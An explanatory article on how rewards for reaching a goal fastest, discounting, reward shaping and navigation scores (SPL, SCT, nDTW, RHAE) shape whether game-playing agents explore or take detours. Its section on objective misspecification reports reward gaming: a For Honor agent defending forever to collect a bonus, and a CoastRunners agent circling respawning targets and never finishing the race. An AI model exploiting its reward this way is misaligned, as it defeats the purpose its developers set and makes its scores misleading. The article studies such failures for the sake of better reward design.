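# Speed and curiosity in game-playing agents: what happens when an agent is rewarded for reaching the goal fastest

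## Game-playing agents, rewards and the two meanings of exploration

A game-playing agent is a program that observes a video game and chooses actions in it. Game studios use such agents to control characters and test levels, and AI laboratories use them to measure progress. Many agents have a target to reach, such as an exit or a point on a map, and their developers often train and score them on how quickly they reach it. Human players are less direct and may climb a tower, follow a side path to its end or look through an empty house on the way. Many levels are designed to encourage these detours, but an agent trained only for speed gets no reward for them. Whether this is a fault depends on the agent's purpose and whose wishes it should serve.

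### Agents and rewards

In an invented game level, a character starts at one edge of a map and has to reach a gate at the other. The direct route takes 60 steps. Visiting a ruined tower off to one side adds 20 steps. A place like the tower, which is tempting to visit but not needed to reach the goal, is a secondary attraction, and the 20 extra steps are a detour.

An agent could learn this level by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action (a step north, say) and gets back a number, the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, usually a neural network. One run from the start to the gate is an episode, after which the level resets. Over many episodes, training changes the policy to increase the total reward. The method assumes that people can express whatever they mean by a goal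 as maximising the expected total reward, which Sutton and Barto (2018) call the "reward hypothesis" in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

If the reward is 1 for reaching the gate and 0 for everything else, an episode of 60 steps and an episode of 6,000 steps both total 1, so training does not favor the shorter one. Sutton and Barto give nearly this case as an exercise, in which a robot in a maze shows no improvement. The usual fix is a step penalty, a small negative reward at every step. In the maze, it is −1 for each step until the robot gets out. With the same penalty on the invented level, a direct run would total −60. The penalty makes training favor a shorter time to goal, meaning the number of steps the agent takes to arrive.

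Discounting is the other common device. Instead of adding up the rewards as they come, the trainer multiplies each one by a factor that shrinks with delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the sixtieth step is worth 0.99⁵⁹, or about 0.55, at the start. Discounting keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end. It also makes a reward worth less the later it arrives.

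So a trainer may reward speed without caring about it, perhaps because time pressure is the easiest way to teach the agent to reach the gate.

### How game characters find their way

Characters in commercial games have mostly navigated without learning, usually with a navigation mesh, or NavMesh. Software divides the walkable surfaces of a level into convex polygons, which a character can cross in a straight line, and links neighbouring polygons in a graph. When a character has to go somewhere, a search algorithm such as A* finds the shortest path through the graph, a smoothing step makes the path look more natural, and a controller moves the character along it. The preference for short routes is therefore older than reinforcement learning in games. A character using a mesh would also walk past the ruined tower unless somebody made the tower its destination.

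The mesh works well for walking but poorly for grappling hooks, jetpacks, teleporters and double jumps (a second jump in mid-air), because these connect surfaces that do not touch. Alonso, Peter and colleagues at the game company Ubisoft describe the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in AAA Video Games* (2021; "AAA" means big-budget). Developers have to add each such connection to the graph as a link. Software can find some links by simulating jumps, but the number of possible connections grows very quickly, which slows the search for a path. With too few links, characters crowd together at the same crossing points. On a toy map with nine buildings, the group took a few hours to place 54 links by hand, the fewest that would make every spot reachable.

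Their alternative was to drop the mesh and train a neural network to get from any point on a map to any other. The network received a depth image, a coarse three-dimensional map of nearby obstacles and the position of the goal. It put out four controls: jump, forward, strafe and rotate. Alonso, Goumard and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the paper under the same title, give the reward at step t as

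R = max(D_best − D, 0) + α + 1[D ≤ ε]

where D is the agent's present straight-line distance from the goal and D_best the smallest distance it had reached earlier in the episode. The first term pays the agent for getting closer than it has ever been, so shuffling back and forth earns nothing. The second, α, is a step penalty. The third pays 1 on arrival, which means coming within a distance ε of the goal. In the group's own gloss, the reward encourages the agent to approach the goal and "reach it as fast as possible". The formula bears this out. Summed over an episode, the first term comes to the starting distance minus the closest distance reached, which is practically the same for every route that arrives. Discounting aside, only the step penalty separates a quick route from a slow one.

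The agent reached its goal in 100% of attempts on the toy map. On a more realistic map 300 metres square, Ubisoft reported a rate of 93% in a blog post also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in AAA Video Games*, and noted that some of the missed goals may have had no valid path. Alonso, Peter and colleagues then moved the system into the engine of Hyper Scape, which Ubisoft had recently released, and measured 90% on maps 400 metres square and 74% on the full map, a kilometre square. These figures are now old, and the agent never shipped in the game. They also measure only whether the agent arrived, so an agent that reached the goal by an absurd route or in an absurd manner scored as well as any other.

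The Hyper Scape agent did move oddly, jumping a great deal. Joshua Romoff, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with Ubisoft (2022) that the agent had no sprint action, and that jumping while twisting the camera moved it a little faster than walking. The agent was rewarded for speed, so it jumped even though nobody had asked it to.

### What the agents are for

The hopping is hardly a defect for the use Romoff had in mind. The main purpose of the Hyper Scape work was to test whether players could reach every part of a map, and a tester learns something from an agent that finds an unexpected way of moving.

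Yannakakis and Togelius (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Games*, sort the uses of game-playing programs by whether the program plays to win or to produce an experience, and by whether it takes the player's role or another one. In research benchmarks, the program plays to win in the player's role, as AlphaGo does in Go. In automated playtesting, the program also takes the player's role, but the studio wants to learn what a level is like to play. Non-player characters (the enemies, companions and bystanders that the game controls) take other roles and produce an experience for the player. One of the book's examples is Ellie, the companion in The Last of Us.

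A speed objective suits some of these uses better than others. A benchmark needs a number for comparing agents, and time to goal is a clear one. In playtesting, a fast agent can check whether the gate is reachable, but it can't tell a studio whether people will notice the tower. Romoff made a similar distinction, expecting human testers to keep judging quests and the other parts of a game that are meant to be fun.

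There is an old argument that success is the wrong thing for non-player characters to maximise. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, argues that the AI in a game exists to create an experience for the player, and that everything else is subordinate to this. One of Dill's examples is the original Warcraft, a strategy game in which the computer sent waves of attackers until the player's defences had almost collapsed, and then stopped. This is a rather good way to give every player a close battle, though it is hopeless as an attempt to win.

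However, Dill's argument does not necessarily favour characters that wander. Human players often change their minds, but Dill warns that a computer-controlled character that does the same tends to look broken. Players might see a companion who keeps wandering off towards towers as either curious or broken.

### Objective misspecification

Ubisoft's researchers ran into a simpler failure in For Honor, a fighting game. They wanted their agent to defend more, so they gave it a bonus for defending. The agent learned to collect the bonus very effectively, but it was useless because it defended forever and never ended the fight.

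The general name for this is objective misspecification, a gap between the objective an agent is given and what the people who gave it want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour in AI systems and attributes many of them to a tension between a designer's implicit goals and an explicit reward. In one, researchers trained an agent on the in-game score of CoastRunners, a boat race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, knocking them over. It scored about 20% more than human players on average but didn't finish the race, which a reward for speed might have encouraged it to do.

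Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments. In a flawed environment, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent gets around the task through a glitch or a missing constraint. A programmer can fix a glitch without changing the reward. Passing by the ruined tower involves no glitch, so if anything is wrong there, it is the reward.

Whether the agent's behavior is wrong depends on whose wishes it is judged by, and at least three parties can have wishes about the level. The trainer chooses the reward. The level designer put the tower there, presumably hoping that somebody would climb it. The player may want to climb it, get to the gate quickly, or do something that neither the trainer nor the designer thought of. For example, Romoff remembers retreating up mountains in open-world games to watch the pursuing enemies crash into the slope, which the designers probably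 hadn't planned.

An objective is misspecified only if it fails to capture what the person who set it wanted. If a trainer wants to know whether the gate is reachable and gets an agent that runs straight to it, the objective is well specified, even if the level's designer wanted the agent to explore the tower. If the studio then uses the same agent to estimate how much of the level players will see, the objective is misspecified for that purpose, although the reward is unchanged. Anyone who claims that a speed-trained agent "misses the point" of a level therefore needs to say who wanted it to do something else.

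The designer's wishes are also the hardest to write down. Dill points out that designers describe the experience they want in words like "fun" and "excitement", and asks how anyone would turn those into a function for a learning algorithm to maximise. Trainers often count steps instead, partly because steps are easy to count.

### Two distinctions about exploration

In reinforcement learning, "exploration" means trying things during training so as to choose better later on, which has little to do with looking around a ruin. Sutton and Barto present it in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, as one half of a dilemma. An agent has to repeat actions that have produced reward before in order to collect more, but it can only discover such actions by trying ones it has not yet chosen.

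An agent can explore a great deal during training and still end up with no tendency to look around. Early in training on the invented level, its actions are close to random, and it may reach the tower by chance hundreds of times over thousands of episodes. With a step penalty, each visit earns a lower total reward than a direct run, so training makes further visits less likely, and the finished policy goes straight to the gate. The learning algorithm Ubisoft used, Soft Actor-Critic, adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which helps an agent find routes but doesn't reward it for seeing the places along them. Exploration as behaviour, by contrast, means wandering, looking and visiting in the finished game, whether by a person or a trained agent. Better exploration during training may simply produce an agent that finds the direct route sooner.

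Exploration as behaviour can be divided further by motive. A player who climbs the tower to see where the gate is explores instrumentally, because the information should help in reaching the goal. A player who climbs it for the view, or just to find out what is up there, explores for its own sake. The two may look identical from outside, but one way to tell them apart is to give the player a complete map. The first player would then have no reason to climb the tower, while the second still would, although the map might spoil some of the surprise.

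Commercial games have long had characters that explore instrumentally. In the strategy game Kohan 2, as Dill recounts, the computer opponent sent out scouts to find resources, and every thirty seconds or so the program gave it a chance to scout an area where the developers knew there was something good. Exploration for its own sake is harder to find in a machine. The nearest example is an agent trained on a curiosity reward, which is computed from how new, surprising or informative an observation is. Dharna and colleagues describe one that played Pokémon Red and earned reward for unfamiliar sights. In that game an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before anything important happens, so its trainer had a practical reason to reward novelty along the way. The motive for adding the reward may therefore have been instrumental, but the agent earned it for new sights whether or not they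 helped it progress.

The motive for exploring determines whether the reward should include it. Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should express what the trainer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning rather than for taking pieces. By that rule, instrumental exploration needs no separate reward. If looking from the tower saves more steps than the climb takes, a reward for speed already favours climbing, and a capable enough learner will discover this. A visit that the trainer wants for its own sake does belong in the reward, because an agent rewarded only for reaching the gate quickly gains nothing from it.

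## What a reward for speed does to a detour

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, trained two agents to cross a map in a game by the studio Ninja Theory. The agents were baselines for a test of whether people can tell an agent's movement from a human player's. The character starts on an island, jumps to the main map, which measures about 500 by 320 metres, and has to reach one of 16 possible goal locations. An episode ends on arrival or after 210 steps, about 50 seconds of play. The reward has four terms:

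- −0.01 at every step
- −1 for dying, since the character can fall off the edge of the map
- a reward for getting closer to the goal
- +1 for reaching it

*Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) reused these agents and observed that every term in their reward encourages them to reach the goal as quickly as possible. After training, the agents needed about 60 steps, or 12 seconds. The direct route on the invented map with the ruined tower happens to be the same length, so the same reward can be tried there.

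### The price of the tower

If we leave out the reward for getting closer for now, the direct route returns 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The route by way of the tower takes 80 steps and returns 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore skips the tower unless something there adds more than 0.20 to its reward.

The whole difference comes from the step penalty, because the arrival reward is the same on both routes. The arrival reward would matter only if the detour made the agent miss the deadline, and with a limit of 210 steps the agent has 150 to spare.

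The penalty for dying can discourage a detour or encourage one. It equals the penalty for 100 steps, so if the tower's stairs carried a 5% chance of a fatal fall, visiting the tower would add 0.05 to the expected penalty. But if the direct route ran along a cliff with a 30% chance of a fatal fall, and the way past the tower were safe, the agent would go by the tower, because the direct route would have an expected penalty of 0.30 and the detour a penalty of 0.20. It would make the detour for safety, and would do the same if the tower were a blank wall.

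Other speed rewards penalize the same 20-step detour differently. With −1 per step and no arrival reward, the direct route returns −60 and the route through the tower returns −80, so the tower must provide a reward of more than 20 to make the detour worthwhile. As *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) notes, the value of any state under the −1 reward is minus the length of the shortest path from there to the goal. A perfectly trained agent's estimate of the tower's value would thus depend only on the tower's distance from the gate.

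Some designers use a ratio instead. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), half of the reward in a maze task is for progress towards the goal. The other half is multiplied by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The tower route would earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 60/80 = 0.875, which is 0.125 less than the direct route's reward of 1.

### Discounting alone

Discounting the rewards causes the same problem even without a step penalty. With a discount rate of 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the gate, discounted once for each step walked, the direct route is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.547, at the start, and the tower route is worth 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.448, so the agent again goes straight to the gate. (The formula in the previous section leaves the first step undiscounted, which would raise both figures by about 1%.)

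The two devices reduce the value of a detour differently. A step penalty of 0.01 subtracts 0.20 for a 20-step detour, wherever it occurs. Discounting takes about 18% off the value of whatever reward still lies ahead, which is a small amount if the reward is distant and already heavily discounted. If the gate were 300 steps away, a 20-step detour would lower the value of the journey by only about 0.009. A bonus of 0.01 at a tower ten steps into the walk would then be just enough to attract the agent, whereas with a step penalty the bonus would still have to be 0.20.

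Trainers often combine a step penalty with a discount rate, as Devlin and colleagues did with a discount rate of 0.996. With both, the direct route on the invented map is worth about 0.25 and the tower route about 0.04. These values still leave out the reward for approach.

Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, prove a general version of this. If a discounted task has one rewarding state, which ends the episode, then a policy that always takes a shortest path to it is optimal. If several states carry rewards, an optimal policy still takes shortest paths between the ones it visits. The proof assumes that the agent can expect some positive reward, and random or multi-goal tasks need further assumptions. So a bonus at the tower would get the agent to go up the tower and then on to the gate by the quickest routes, without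 exploring the ruins.

Sohn and colleagues applied the theorem by penalizing the agent during training whenever it could have covered its last few unrewarded steps in fewer steps. This sped up learning in four sets of test environments, including Atari games, and worked better than methods that reward novelty. In tasks with few rewards, discouraging detours directly can be good engineering because the optimal policy would not make them.

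### Why a reward for approach changes nothing

That leaves the third term of the baseline reward. It might seem to discourage the tower further, because the agent has to turn away from the gate, or perhaps to encourage it, because the agent gets to approach the gate a second time. In its simplest form it does neither. Let d₀ be the distance to the gate at the start and dₜ the distance after t steps, and let each step pay the distance it saves. Over a route of N steps the payments add up to

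(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_N−1 − d_N) = d₀ − d_N

Each distance in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. On any route that reaches the goal, d_N is zero and the total is d₀, whether the route took 60 steps, 80 or 6,000. The agent loses some reward as it walks away from the gate to the tower and gets the same amount back afterwards. The same is true of Ubisoft's variant.

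With discounting, the cancellation is no longer exact. The reward for coming back arrives later than the charge for walking away, so it is worth a little less, and the detour becomes slightly more expensive. A small change to the formula repairs this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. Minus the distance to the gate would serve as a potential, for example.

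Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding such a term to any reward, a technique called potential-based reward shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added term may make a worse policy look optimal. Shaping gives an agent hints along the way to help it learn sooner, and they reported that it substantially reduced learning time.

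Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lists the theorem's conditions for tasks without discounting. The task must have an end state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no further reward. Every policy must eventually reach that end state, and the end state's potential must be zero.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the end of an episode needs care even with discounting. If an episode stops after N steps in state s_N, and U is the total discounted reward without shaping, the total with shaping is

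U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is the same for every route from a given start, so it can't affect the choice between them. The middle term depends on where the episode ends. In Grześ's example, one exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. At any discount rate above 10/99, the shaped agent prefers the exit with no reward. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when time runs out.

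Suppose a designer tries to get the agent to climb the tower by giving the top a high potential, say 0.5. The agent gains 0.5 on the way up, loses it on the way down, and has still spent 20 steps. Shaping with a potential is safe because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and for the same reason no potential can justify the visit if the original reward did not. A designer who wants the agent to visit the tower has to change the task's reward in a way that does alter the optimal policy.

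Such changes can encourage extra steps. If each step closer earns a reward r and steps away carry no penalty, an agent may collect more reward by moving back and forth or even circling. According to a condition in *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024), a reward of R at the target prevents this if r is below R(1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.02 when R is 1 and γ is 0.99.

### When a fast agent explores

A speed objective can also send an agent up the tower. Suppose the road to the gate forks and one branch is blocked. The agent can't see which one from the ground, but it can from the top of the tower. If it picks the wrong branch, it loses 60 steps.

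An agent that doesn't climb takes 60 steps half of the time and 120 the other half. The average is 90, for an expected return of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. An agent that climbs always takes 80 steps and gets 0.20, so climbing is better. Now let the mistake cost only 30 steps. Gambling takes 75 steps on average and returns 0.25, and the agent stays on the ground. The climb is worth its 20 steps only if the mistake costs more than 40. (With discounting alone, the break-even point is about 45 steps, because each further step of delay costs a little less than the one before, which makes gambling somewhat more attractive.)

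Decision theorists call the expected saving the value of information. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) uses the idea to decide when a learning agent should try something unfamiliar. New knowledge can change the agent's future rewards only by changing what it does, so it is useful only if it reveals that an action the agent thought inferior is the best one, or that its favourite is worse than the runner-up. The gain is the difference in value between the new choice and the old one. The agent averages this gain over everything it might learn about an action, then adds the average as a bonus to that action's expected value before choosing.

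By this standard, seeing the blocked road is worth up to 30 steps. Anything else the agent might see at the top of the tower, such as a mural or the sea, is worth nothing because it would not help the agent choose a branch.

The arithmetic assumes that an agent can work out what it would learn, but many planning methods cannot do this. *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty* (2024) starts with a planner for partly unknown maps that treats looking into an unseen area only as a penalty. The improved version subtracts an estimate of how much better the planner would do if its map included that area. It uses an estimate because an exact figure would generally take too much computation. The correction makes the planner better at pursuing its existing objective without adding exploration as a goal.

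An experiment in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) closely resembles the fork in the road. A small grid had two goals, one that gave a reward and one that gave a loss. A cue at the end of a dead-end corridor showed which was which. Each agent had 200 trials of at most 25 steps.

| Agent | Trials in which it visited the cue | Trials in which it reached the paying goal | Average steps to a goal |
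|---|---|---|---|
| Plans as if its uncertainty will resolve itself for free | 1% | 36.5% | 13.1 |
| Weighs information against delay at a fixed rate | 0% | 45% | 6.0 |
| The same, with preferences that make a loss costlier | 100% | over 99% | 12.3 |
| Must gather a minimum of information | 100% | 84% | 12.5 |

The second agent did attach some value to information, but it gave more weight to reaching the goal soon. It therefore skipped the cue and rushed to the nearer goal, which was the right one less than half the time. Once its preferences were changed to rank a blind gamble below waiting, it went to the cue on every trial. This is the same comparison as with the 30-step and 60-step mistakes, though these agents were not trained on a step penalty. The fourth agent failed for a different reason. It could plan only six steps ahead, and after reading the cue it sometimes hesitated in the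 corridor, from which no six-step plan reached a goal.

Exploration of this kind stops when there is nothing useful left to learn. In another experiment in the same work, an agent could investigate either a cue or a gate that led to an unknown place. The gate always led to the same place, and the agent remembered what it learned between trials. It investigated the gate in each of the first 29 trials, then went to the cue in every later one. The cue remained useful because the rewarded goal changed at random between trials. When the experimenter wiped the agent's memory of the gate after each trial, it kept investigating the gate indefinitely.

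The lookout loses its use early for an agent trained on a single fixed level. If the same branch is always blocked, the agent learns which one after enough episodes and no longer needs to climb to find out. Many agents also receive a good deal of information without having to look for it. Devlin and colleagues' baseline agents observed the distance and direction of the goal throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in AAA Video Games* notes that, on a static map, an agent that knows its own position has no hidden information left. Climbing could remain worthwhile if the block moved in every episode, but the agent would still climb only to find the block.

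### No value of its own

Under the baseline reward without discounting, two routes that both reach the goal, take equally long and carry the same risk of death have the same return, whatever lies along them. A detour therefore has no value of its own. If there were two direct routes of 60 steps, one of them through the tower's courtyard, the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Visiting the tower incurs a penalty for the steps it takes, but the agent will still go there for a shortcut, for safety or for any other reward that exceeds the penalty. A rule against entering the tower would keep the agent out even when the lookout saves 60 steps, and no bonus at the top would change that.

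A smaller step penalty still gives the agent no reason to visit the tower. With a penalty of 0.0001 per step, the visit reduces the total reward by 0.002, and the optimal policy still skips it. A real agent might wander more, because training has trouble picking up such small differences, but it would wander into an empty corner as readily as up the tower.

In many tasks, the designer wants the agent to avoid detours. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to bring its fingertip to a target quickly. One version of the reward was −1 per step until arrival. Another penalized the arm at every step for its distance from the target and gave it 1 for each step inside the target. The arm learned more slowly with the plain step penalty, but eventually reached the target about three times as fast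 on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. The group also used the step penalty to train four real robots from camera images, in two to three hours each. The researchers didn't need the arm to look around on the way, so the step penalty covered everything they wanted.

A step penalty added to help training removes detours from the finished policy, but it also makes the agent search more systematically while it learns. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts an earlier argument about agents that start with all their value estimates at zero. If the only reward is at the goal, the time they need to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a step penalty, each action the agent tries starts to look worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it moves on to those, and the learning time grows only with the number of actions times the square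 of the number of states.

A designer who picks −0.01 for this reason is trying to make learning work. The resulting 0.20 penalty for visiting the tower is a by-product, not a decision that the tower is worth less than that. The penalty is an error only if the designer would gladly have let the agent use 20 steps on the visit, and in that case more training will only make the agent better at avoiding the tower.

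Devlin and colleagues ultimately wanted agents that behave like people, and a reward based only on speed and safe arrival describes that aim poorly. But they chose these agents as a baseline to represent the current state of the art, and the reward was reasonable for that purpose. Milani and colleagues, who did want a more human-like agent, argued that maximising the task reward alone was unlikely to produce one. They kept the four terms of the earlier reward and added penalties for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving too slowly. The penalty for slowness is another 0.01 per step, so an agent that stops to look at the view loses twice as much reward per step as before.

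## How benchmarks score speed

A benchmark scores agents after training, whatever reward they learned from. The score can still affect how the final agent behaves, because developers use it to decide which version to keep. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) trained simulated robots and, for each one, kept the network that did best on the speed score they were proposing. An agent may therefore end up favoring speed even if its reward contained no step penalty. Most speed scores compare the agent's route with a reference route, and how much a detour to explore a ruined tower lowers the score depends largely on that reference.

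### Success weighted by path length

Navigation researchers mostly use success weighted by path length, or SPL. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed it on behalf of a working group that wanted a single number for comparing agents, since research teams were testing theirs in incompatible ways. Over N test episodes,

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

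where Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. To succeed, the agent has to stop close enough to the goal and signal that it is done. Stumbling past the goal without recognising it earns nothing.

On the invented map, a direct run scores 60/60 = 1 and a run by way of the tower scores 60/80 = 0.75. (The maze reward in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* contained the same ratio.) An agent that never visits the tower but fails to reach the gate in a quarter of its episodes also averages 0.75. Anderson and colleagues give a similar pair of cases, both with an SPL of 0.5: one agent takes the best path but arrives only half the time, and the other always arrives but walks twice as far as it needs to. SPL alone can't distinguish an agent that always arrives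 by a longer route from one that takes the shortest route but sometimes fails, so it helps to report the success rate too.

How much a detour lowers an SPL score also depends on the length of the route. Twenty extra steps lower the score by 0.25 on a 60-step route but only by about 0.06 on a 300-step route, whereas a step penalty takes off the same amount in both cases. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the known faults of SPL. It means that SPL figures from datasets with different typical distances are not comparable. The paper also objects that all failures score 0, whether the agent crossed 30 metres and stopped just outside the goal area or never moved at all. An agent that walks nearly the same path every time, but by chance stops sometimes just inside the goal area and sometimes just outside, will swing between a high score and 0, so testers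 need many episodes to get a steady average.

Another fault on their list, which matters more for curiosity, is that SPL measures distance, so turning on the spot doesn't lower the score. An agent could turn a full circle before every move to build up a panorama. On the invented map, it could stop at the roadside, look at the tower for as long as the episode allowed and still score 1, whereas visiting the tower would lower its score by a quarter. A step penalty would reduce the agent's reward for each turn, just as it does for each step forward.

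### Time instead of distance

Yokoyama and colleagues proposed to measure time. Their score, success weighted by completion time, is

SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

for a single episode, where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which an agent with the same physical abilities could have reached the goal. If every step on the invented map takes equally long, the tower visitor scores 0.75 again. If it then stays at the top for as long as 20 steps would take, its SPL is still 0.75 but its SCT falls to 60/100 = 0.60.

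The group was thinking of how robots move. The shortest path is not always the fastest, because turning takes time. Their simulated robot drove at up to 0.25 metres per second and turned at up to 10 degrees per second. If it starts facing away from the goal, turning round on the spot takes 18 seconds, enough time to drive 4.5 metres. A robot that can steer while driving may arrive sooner by setting off at once in a wide curve, but its SPL score would be lower because the curve is longer.

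T is harder to compute than the shortest path because it depends on the robot's speed limits and starting direction. The group had to write a search program that links randomly chosen positions with short arcs until it finds a quick route. They had considered averaging completion times, but an average doesn't show how much faster the robot could have been, and it rises when the test buildings are larger. On a real robot, the agent that could steer while driving followed trajectories 35% faster than one that had to stop to turn, though both had the same top speeds.

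### What the reference takes for granted

SPL's reference path is the one someone with a complete map would take. *StopWatch* (2026), which is about finding objects in unfamiliar buildings, criticizes this choice because an agent searching for an object doesn't know where it is. It therefore reports a second version of SPL, in which ℓ is the length of the route an expert program takes when it also has to explore.

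In the level with the blocked road, an agent can climb the tower to see which way is open (80 steps) or guess (60 or 120 steps). The climber's SPL is 60/80, or 0.75, and the guesser's average SPL is (1 + 0.5)/2, also 0.75. A step penalty favoured the climber here, but SPL penalises guessing less, because each further wasted step lowers the ratio by less than the one before.

The reference also depends on what the task asks for. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a navigation benchmark in Minecraft built from 30 reconstructions of real places, including Buckingham Palace and Midtown Manhattan. Each of its 180 tasks lists 2 to 12 stops to visit in order, and the reference path runs through all of them. If the invented level's instruction were to visit the tower and then the gate, the reference would be 80 steps. Without either agent changing its route, the tower visitor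 would score 1, and the agent that ran straight to the gate would score 0 for missing a stop.

Of the eight models Cao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 85.6%, with an SPL of 53.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9% with an SPL of 50.4%. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average directness of the successful runs, about 63% for Astra and 68% for Opus. Opus's successful runs therefore appear more direct, but the two models succeeded on different sets of tasks, and the tasks Opus failed may have had the most winding routes. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash travelled the shortest distance but completed only 27% of the tasks. It stayed in one place for more than half of its turns, often looking at the map or opening menus.

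Free turning helped Astra in a task set in Hagia Sophia. Astra and the older Claude Opus 5 entered the same passage and saw the same door ahead. Astra turned right on the spot, noticed a staircase and climbed it towards its target. Opus 5 walked to the door and left the building, although the opening to the stairs had been visible on its right.

### Following a described route

An instruction can also describe a whole route. In vision-and-language navigation, an agent tries to follow a person's description of a walk through a building the agent has never seen. Room-to-Room, the field's first dataset, contains only direct routes to the goal. An agent that ignores the description and takes the shortest path will therefore follow the described route by accident, and it will score well on both success rate and SPL. The survey *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) notes that a path may have a high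 SPL without following the instructions at all.

In 2019 Vihan Jain and colleagues made a harder dataset, Room-for-Room, by joining pairs of these routes end to end. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) explains that the described route is no longer the shortest one. Some of the joined routes lead back to where they began, so an agent that never moved would count as having arrived. Jain's group also proposed a new score, coverage weighted by length score, which measures how much of the described route the agent covers. *Masked Path Modeling for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) explains that such scores are needed because the usual ones are heavily biased towards reaching the goal and ignore the path.

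A later measure also takes account of the order in which the agent passes through places. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, match the points of the agent's path Q to the points of the described path R. They keep both in order and choose the matching with the smallest total distance, DTW(R, Q). The score is

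nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

where |R| is the number of points in the described path and d is the distance from the goal within which a run counts as successful. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the paths diverge. SDTW is the same score multiplied by 1 for a successful run and by 0 for a failed one.

Suppose the tower stands ten steps off the road, the agent has to come back the same way, and d is three steps. If the instruction leads past the tower, an agent that visits it scores 1 and one that runs straight to the gate scores about 0.66. If the instruction leads straight to the gate, the direct runner scores 1 and the visitor about 0.58. A path-fidelity score therefore favours the detour only when the instruction includes it, so whoever writes the instruction, rather than the map, determines whether the agent should visit the tower.

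Ilharco and colleagues compared the measure with human judgment. Nine people ranked sets of five computer-generated paths by how much they would want a robot to take each one if they had told it to follow a given path. In the study of scores that require success, SDTW agreed with the human ranking better than SPL did in 219 sets and worse in 17.

Ilharco and colleagues also trained two agents, one rewarded for approaching the goal and the other for matching the described route. On Room-for-Room both reached the goal in nearly 29% of attempts. The agent with the route reward was somewhat more faithful, with an nDTW of 30.4% against 26.9%, and had a higher SPL, 21.4% against 15.0%. They attribute the higher SPL to the lengths of its paths, not to where the paths went. By contrast, the agent introduced in *BabyWalk* (2020) did better than its rivals overall, but a rival that learned from a goal-based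 reward had a higher SPL on Room-for-Room and two datasets with longer routes. SPL, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent followed its instructions. Researchers still use it but have added other measures. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls SPL a key metric and lists nDTW and SDTW beside it.

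### RHAE and its human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based video games for testing how efficiently an AI system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. Each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal.

The games' score is relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the Foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median, such as the third-best of four or five. If h is this human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions, the score for the level is

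S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for as long as it likes without adding to the total.

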